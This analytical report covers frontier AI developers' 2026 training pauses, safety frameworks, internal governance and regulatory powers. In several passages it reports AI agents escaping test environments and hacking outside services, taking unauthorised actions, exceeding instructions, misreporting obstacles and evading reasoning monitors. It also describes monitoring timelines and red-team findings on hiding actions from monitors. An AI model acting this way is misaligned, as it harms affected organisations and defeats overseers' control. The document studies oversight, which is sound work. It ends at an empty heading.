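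Axios reported that President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Without government backing, a company that agrees to slow down has to trust its competitors' promises to do the same.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI asked for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. OpenAI wanted countries to agree on what counts as good evidence of safety and how rigorous technical safeguards should be, in discussions covering both open and closed models. It also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous AI self-improvement until it can be done safely.

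Agreements between competitors to slow development attract suspicion because the companies may also be protecting their profits. Business Today noted accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress to control the market. An agreement limited to specific dangerous abilities, with published evidence for each delay, would be easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down.

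The most detailed proposals came at the end of November. Amodei presented ideas for laws on the pace of the most advanced development, and OpenAI published its plan for shared capability limits a few hours later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws partly on TechCrunch. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. It cited its own recent pause in training and testing, which it said had hurt it competitively. It had paused without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

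OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Compliance would also be difficult to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores, the main measure it proposed, are hard to compare between companies. They also miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the scores it published for its own models with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A company's scores might therefore stay below a shared limit while its models became much more capable, and its competitors would have no reliable way to find out.

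A trustworthy agreement could also reduce the security developers need. Anthropic suggests that organisations bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The security they need would then depend on the most capable attacker outside the agreement. If that attacker is a leading state, a developer still needs protection at about SL4, no matter how many companies have agreed to slow down.

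## What have developers done when safeguards fell short?

In 2025, developers mostly responded to dangerous capabilities by adding safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training, delayed releases and, in one case, abandoned a model shortly before its planned launch. Possible misuse prompted some of these decisions, but models' own actions prompted more of them.

The table lists the main cases up to the end of November 2026. It leaves out stops that the US government forced, such as the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which Fortune (2026) reported in July.

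| When | What the developer did | How long it lasted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | No stop | Possible misuse for weapons |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI delayed an open-weight model | Several weeks | Risks of weights that nobody can recall |
| February 2026 | Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | About four months | Possible misuse for hacking |
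| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Mainly the models' own conduct |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused some training and testing | Several weeks | The models' own conduct |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused work on Astra that lacked new security controls | Different for each project | Astra's hacking ability |
| By September 2026 | Meta delayed a Muse model | Not clear | Safety and security concerns |
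| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's own conduct |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | The model's own conduct |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Theft of the weights, and the model's conduct |
| November 2026 | Anthropic held back some newer models from general release | Until its misuse filters improve | Possible misuse by customers |

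### Upgrading instead of stopping

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It therefore applied its stricter ASL-3 standard as a precaution. Under this standard, filters checked customers' conversations for help with such weapons. Anthropic also protected the model's weights with measures such as two-person approval for access and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. The standard did not protect against sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic had excluded from its scope eight days earlier.

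Anthropic could upgrade to these safeguards without stopping because it had prepared them in advance. Acting without proof also had a fairly small downside, since some of the filtering and security would have been unnecessary if Opus 4 turned out to be less dangerous than Anthropic feared.

OpenAI did much the same for biology in June 2025. As its models approached the High level of its framework, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for hacking.

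Extra filters are little use for a model whose weights the developer is about to publish. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time in four weeks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Chief executive Sam Altman wanted more time to test the riskiest areas before release, because OpenAI would not be able to take the weights back afterward. The company published the model a few weeks later, in August.

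Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release for much longer, from February to June 2026, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected users access to a preview in April. Unlike Opus 4, Mythos could do things that Anthropic did not think its filters were ready to control if everyone had access.

### Astra, from warning to release

With Astra, OpenAI came the closest of any developer to having to halt under its own rules. After several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, at which a model can attack many well-protected systems through unknown flaws without human help. It published a notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the next day.

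OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet a new set of security requirements, but let training and tests that met them continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra wherever the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI was already dealing with another incident, which did not involve Astra. In July, its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

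On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described its response to both problems in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This training has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, along with many projects involving Astra or hacking. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did product work.

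OpenAI used the time to rebuild its research systems. It put stronger barriers around machines that run code written by models, cut riskier work off from the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. It also extended monitoring, which had mostly focused on the work it considered most dangerous.

The new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity with every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system finds a problem, which is a long time for an agent that can hack.

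The largest run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put the new requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. In a separate test, it had turned an ordinary account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control.

OpenAI said this ability could cause severe harm if malicious people used Astra for attacks or if Astra took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To counter malicious users, OpenAI relied on stronger refusals, better filters and restricted access.

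OpenAI tested Astra's own conduct by placing tempting targets around the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. The model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. That result is encouraging, although a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

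OpenAI judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk and began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The reasons for the slowdown were mixed. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned. OpenAI's later tests suggest otherwise, because Astra kept to its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra stood out for its hacking ability, which would be dangerous if a criminal used it or if the model misbehaved.

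### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when that duty began, what "development" covers and what counts as specifying a safeguard.

On a lenient reading of its framework, OpenAI complied. It did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and by then it considered the safeguards good enough for release, so it no longer had a reason to halt. Even if the duty to halt began on 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls that day and paused the work that did not meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Some of the work that continued was testing that OpenAI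 needed to find out how dangerous Astra was.

On a stricter reading, OpenAI complied only in part. Most people would take "halt further development" to mean that all training of the model stops. Forlini described the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical level, to give the company time to work out more safeguards. But OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue under tighter security. On 18 August, it was still implementing its new requirements and described them only through examples.

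The two-week pause is inconclusive because it covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and OpenAI explained it in different ways. On 18 August, OpenAI linked the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September, it said the pause had followed the incident. If the pause was mainly a response to that incident, it provides little evidence of how OpenAI treats a model that may be Critical.

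Relying on the date of the designation would also make the rule nearly worthless, because any company could avoid the halt by waiting to confirm the danger until it was ready to continue. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to confirming it, and it used those days to improve its safeguards.

OpenAI probably complied with the letter of its framework, mainly because it decides for itself which safeguards are adequate. But it did not do what an ordinary reader would expect from the word "halt". It did keep its largest run on hold until the new controls had actually been implemented, which was more cautious than the lenient reading required.

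It is harder to tell whether OpenAI met the requirement that Critical safeguards withstand malicious insiders. The 7 August measures included protection for the weights, but neither of the two dangers OpenAI named on 1 September specifically involved theft or staff. OpenAI also said that the danger from the model's own actions applied to internal work as well as release, which suggests it thought of malicious users mainly as customers.

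The new monitoring may catch some employees who misuse Astra. It checks for data theft and unauthorised access, and since August it has covered every use of the model with tools. It might not cover an employee who only asks Astra questions without giving it tools.

### Pauses after models broke their limits

Anthropic found that its models had also got into real organisations' systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. It also suspended hacking evaluations run with outside partners and some of its riskier training environments.

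About 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers took on safeguards and security work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Such criteria are useful because they tie the end of a pause to finished work rather than a date.

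Anthropic disclosed the pause around the end of August. In mid-August, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic stopped only part of its training. But readers of the mid-August statement could easily have thought that no training was paused.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was broader than the summer pause, covering training and testing of all the company's most capable models. OpenAI contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems.

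The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They could use these to leave their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had not found an easy route to the internet that would also hide the agents from its monitors.

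After repairs, OpenAI resumed training without live internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It did not announce the restart until three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

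In November, OpenAI described a faster way to stop a model. According to the Chinese technology site IThome, OpenAI's "control room" can cut off further output from a research project within 35 seconds of a command. This speeds up the shutdown itself, but monitors still have to notice the problem and someone still has to give the command.

In September, OpenAI also decided to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI also disliked how it reported back to users about its work.

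Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding, from the new model's safety document, that it did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that it was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

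Those comparisons are with the original GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved. Even so, the failure of GPT-6.1 led to a product that was in some ways harder to supervise than the original. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for hacking and is the first model OpenAI has released at its High level for AI self-improvement.

Less is known about Meta's delay of its Muse model. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned "safety and security concerns", which could mean misuse, theft or the model's own behaviour.

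### A delay to protect the weights

Anthropic's next stop was the only one for which a developer gave the theft of weights as a main reason. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

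Investors had heard about this earlier. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month to better protect the weights against theft.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods too. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though this count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them would have helped a thief.

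The timing makes sense because nobody can steal a model's weights before the model exists. But six weeks is far too short to build SL4 protection, so the delay is most useful if it lets Anthropic finish security work that was already well under way.

Outsiders cannot confirm how long the delay is because, as Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal trouble. That legal risk makes the prospectus stronger evidence than a company normally offers for a pause outsiders cannot see.

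Anthropic also held back some of its newer models from general release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as a way to let safety and security catch up with development. Tech Trenches adds that the company is waiting for better filters against misuse. Anthropic still released updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the hold does not cover all releases.

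Both companies may soon face larger decisions. In late November, employees told Axios that some unreleased models were so capable and hard to control that they might never reach the public, according to the Brazilian report *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026). The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced either step for its whole next generation of models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk.

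Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What prompted the stops

The table contains one upgrade and ten stops. Four of the stops were mainly due to the models' own behavior. Anthropic twice held back a release because outside users might misuse the model, and OpenAI probably delayed its open-weight model for the same reason. Work on Astra was paused for both reasons. Theft was a main reason for one stop, Anthropic's pretraining delay, and Meta's reason is unclear. No developer publicly gave abuse by its own staff as a main reason for any of them.

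The closest case to insider abuse was contractors' use of Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic closed off their access but does not appear to have paused any training or release in response.

This count is a poor guide to how dangerous theft and insiders are. Developers get much clearer warnings about badly behaved models than about theft and insider abuse, which are easier to miss. When an AI agent breaks into another company, for example, the victim can find the evidence and complain in public. Developers also have reason to keep quiet about weak security, because announcing it would attract attackers.

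Measures that contain AI models can also reduce the risk of theft and insider abuse. When OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet to contain its models, it also made it harder for outsiders to reach the weights or send them out. Better logs can expose misconduct by employees as well as by AI agents. But a network that contains an AI agent may not stop an administrator with legitimate access, and the repairs after the summer's incidents were mostly not designed to address that risk.

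### What a pause costs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the full cost of a pause. OpenAI said that its summer changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the later pause hurt it competitively. The only public figure, an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million, is for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack, not for the pause.

Idle machines probably cost less than it seems, because OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs, tests and customer services during the summer and could use many of its chips for them. Staff time is a more certain expense. Anthropic's 150 engineers stopped developing new features in the summer, and in the autumn the company began moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects.

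Monitoring costs money long after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, which means running a model to produce answers or actions, requires about 20 percent as much computing as the inference itself. Inference is only part of training, so if it used half of a training run's computing, monitoring all of it would add about 10 percent to the run's total. OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

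A leading company's greatest loss from holding back a model may be its lead over rivals. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also considers six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind, so the same delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over them.

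But OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days that autumn and discarded a planned release, so some of the time Anthropic gave up did not set it back relative to OpenAI.

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news appeared, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models and released new ones, and a delay in training does not reduce revenue until the next model is released late.

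## Who can make a developer stop?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to pause and resume training. Governments can demand information, fine a developer and, in the European Union, force a model off the market. But none of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States appears to give officials an express power to halt a training run, so a few executives and the directors who supervise them make that decision.

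### Who decides inside the company

The table compares the decision rules in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose framework covers its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Internal experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | Internal and external experts, "as needed" |
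| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he chooses | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, through its ordinary authority over executives | Not specified |
| When directors learn of a decision | Not specified, but a board committee can demand reports | Promptly after the two executives approve a risk report | Not specified |

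OpenAI's advisers cannot block a decision. The company's leadership decides each year whether to reappoint them, so an adviser who objects too often could lose the seat. The board's safety committee relies partly on reports from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Several senior people, including a research head or vice president, a safety lead and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

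Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run is unsafe and each reviewer has an even chance of noticing. A single decision-maker would stop it half the time, while three independent reviewers with vetoes would stop it seven times out of eight. Three reviewers would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly blocks one safe run in ten, together they would block about 27 in 100. The real benefit of adding reviewers would probably be smaller, because they read the same documents and work for the same chief executive.

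It is unclear how far OpenAI has adopted the veto. In November, OpenAI said that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. It also said that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not sound like a veto.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about development and deployment, interprets the policy when its meaning is disputed, and receives reports that the company has broken it. A more cautious design would separate these roles. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a risk report only after the officer and the chief executive have approved it.

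Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. It cannot order a pause under the policy, but Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, so it may be able to influence the decision whether to pause through them.

Google's framework describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" throughout the organisation but does not identify who holds them. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes more specific earlier wording, which named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve Google's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Without names, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve a release also run the product.

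A board's formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. This suggests that directors who order an expensive stop may need support from employees and investors to make it last, although the dispute was not about halting a particular model.

### When the decision-makers are the insiders

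Giving the chief executive the final say works badly if the chief executive is the one abusing the model. Anthropic recommends controls that would bind even a chief executive, but its own chief executive is one of the two people who decide whether its risk assessment is adequate.

OpenAI has the same problem at its Critical level. Safeguards at that level must withstand malicious insiders, but OpenAI's leadership accepts whatever risk remains. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insider misuse at its current thresholds. These controls are more useful against a junior employee than against an executive who can approve access.

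Directors can intervene only if they find out about a problem, so they need information that does not pass through the chief executive. Staff are the most likely source. At Anthropic, staff can send anonymous reports to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, a board member must receive it.

The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those an investigation did not support, which makes a complaint harder to suppress. A rule sending complaints about the chief executive straight to a director would be a simple improvement.

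Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations. Its employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, which could help them notice if the leadership had overruled the group.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices that an executive has switched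 off the filters may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

### What outsiders can order

Most outside rules require developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. The table shows what each rule adds and whether anyone can use it to stop a model during development.

| Rule | Main requirement | Can anyone order a stop during development? | Consequence of a breach |
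|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the company's thresholds | No | Damage to reputation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and protect the model | No express power before the model reaches the market | Removal from the market, or fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
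| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Safety audits | Apparently not | Depends on enforcement by the state |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | None in law |

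### What became of the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain one of the plainest promises to stop among these texts. The signatories also agreed to invest in protection against insider threats and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no institution can enforce the promise.

The 16 original signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. At least 12 of the 20 published one, since METR compared frameworks from that many. The commitments therefore did more to get companies to publish policies than to settle what those policies should require.

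Anthropic's current policy lets it continue with a model that falls short of its own recommendations for the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of its Seoul promise. Anthropic could answer that those recommendations are not the thresholds it promised to respect. The Seoul text allows that answer because only the company decides which limits count.

### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

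The EU has the strongest powers of the outside authorities compared here. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models capable of very widespread harm. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its training ends.

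The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A signatory must define in advance which risks it will accept, using measurable tiers based largely on what a model can do. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the model's abilities and how well the safeguards work.

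The signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take measures before continuing. It may need to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

The rule is close to the halt in OpenAI's framework because it covers development as well as release. It has the same weakness, because the developer writes the criteria and makes the first judgement. Under the rule, however, a regulator can question that judgement afterwards.

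The code's security rules apply throughout a model's life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop, and must include insiders. The suggested measures include background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights, limits on copying, and checks for tampering with training data. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

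The code does not set a fixed RAND security level. A company could perhaps argue that the code requires protection against ordinary insiders but not the most sophisticated ones, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does. The Commission could challenge that argument if the model were dangerous enough.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that ignores such a request.

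For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. That is large enough to matter compared with the cost of a delay, and losing access to the European market could cost more.

These powers are much weaker before release. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run, so a developer that plans to sell the model in Europe should assess its risks from then on. But if the developer keeps a dangerous model for internal research and never sells it, the act may not apply at all, even though theft and insider abuse are the main routes to misuse in that case.

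The Commission could try to regulate an unreleased model indirectly, for example if its developer used it to run a product sold in Europe. It could also request better security for a model already on the market, which might force changes to systems that also hold unreleased models. Neither would be a clear order to stop training.

A company that does not sign the code is still bound by the act, and must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

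### State laws in America

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify catastrophic risks, decide whether safeguards are adequate, and protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders or outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

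California law requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. State officials can therefore learn about a dangerous model that customers never see, but they cannot use the summary to order a pause.

SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework. If the framework required a halt and the company carried on, the attorney general could sue. A company can avoid this by leaving its strictest promises out of the framework it publishes for legal purposes.

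OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate compliance documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it meets the California and EU rules. This second framework covers OpenAI's released models, and some internal models where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". An employee asking an unfiltered model for help with a weapon does not clearly fit that description.

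A court might still hold a company to promises it made elsewhere. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so announcing a safety pause that never happened could be illegal. But the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 1 percent of the cost of developing a leading model. The lawsuit and publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine would.

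New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have covered only release, so a developer could still have trained such a model and kept the weights.

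Illinois went further on outside checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as the state that requires safety audits, while state laws more broadly rely on published plans and incident reports. An audit does not itself stop a run, but it can give officials evidence for a lawsuit.

### The White House accord

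On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Each also promised to have an internal team check the controls and an independent auditor or evaluator assess them.

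The fourth promise, which may matter most for a decision to stop, is that a committee of independent directors will receive reports from the internal team and the auditors and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, and the commitments it quotes do not include pausing during repairs.

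The promise to monitor models covers "unintended" hacking by a model more clearly than deliberate abuse by staff, and the quoted text does not mention theft of the model's weights. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how it is tested.

The accord leaves open whether any of this should become law. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include internal risk management, strong governance and independent evaluation. California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a company to hire a reviewer who lacks the necessary skills or independence.

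Governments can sometimes stop a model with laws written for another purpose, as the US government did when it used export controls on two Anthropic models. Such powers can be quick and forceful, but export controls govern who may receive a technology and weren't designed to assess whether its developer can protect the weights from its own staff. A government that relies on them may act for reasons unrelated to the model's safeguards.

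### How outsiders could check a decision

An outsider may want to check whether a developer judged the risk properly, or whether it paused the work it said it had. The available checks provide different kinds of evidence.

| Check | What the outsider can see | What the outsider may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report | The company's evidence and reasoning, including parts withheld from the public | Tests the company did not run, and facts it left out |
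| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, internal systems and changes after a report | Projects or machines the company does not disclose |
| Audit | Whether controls exist and staff followed procedures | Whether the procedures permit too much risk |
| Safety case for a training run | Why the company thinks the run is safe, before it continues | Dangers missing from the argument, or work done outside the run |

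These outsiders normally can't order a stop, but they can make it harder for executives to hide a bad decision from directors, officials or the public.

Anthropic's external review comes closest to checking the judgement itself. Reviewers criticise the company's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce risk. They must have relevant expertise, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic promises not to restrict what reviewers publish, except to protect trade secrets.

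The policy requires a review only when the Trust requests one or for some reports on models above the automated research threshold. A model that could help create new biological weapons but could not automate research would not trigger a review by itself. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would make the reviews more useful for deciding whether to stop.

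Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could follow events as they happen. METR and Redwood's pilot review found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but the two groups had not checked the repairs when they published. An evaluator who stays at the company could test the repairs and see whether staff switch the controls off again.

That evaluator would need to be independent enough to report an unwelcome finding, and would need a contact outside the chief executive's control. Giving the evaluator access also creates a security risk. Inspecting logs does not usually require copying weights, so the company can have the evaluator work on company machines under the same supervision as employees.

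An embedded evaluator is probably the best person to verify a pause. Electricity use alone would not be enough to confirm that a run had stopped, because other work may continue, as OpenAI's smaller runs and customer services did during its summer pause. The evaluator could compare the list of jobs on the company's computers with the work the company had promised to stop, and check when the paused run last saved a checkpoint. Rented computers would need the same checks, because the company could move the run to them.

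Audits work well when it is clear whether a rule was followed. An auditor can check whether two people approved access to the weights, whether logs are complete, and whether former employees still have accounts. Anthropic commissions a review of its main procedural commitments about once a year, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the company could pass even if it made a dangerous decision, as long as it followed every required step.

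An audit of insider controls should also examine executives' accounts and test whether administrators can alter the logs. Otherwise, the auditor may rely on records that the most powerful insiders can edit. Even a good audit covers a limited period, so a company could weaken its controls the following month.

### Safety cases for training runs

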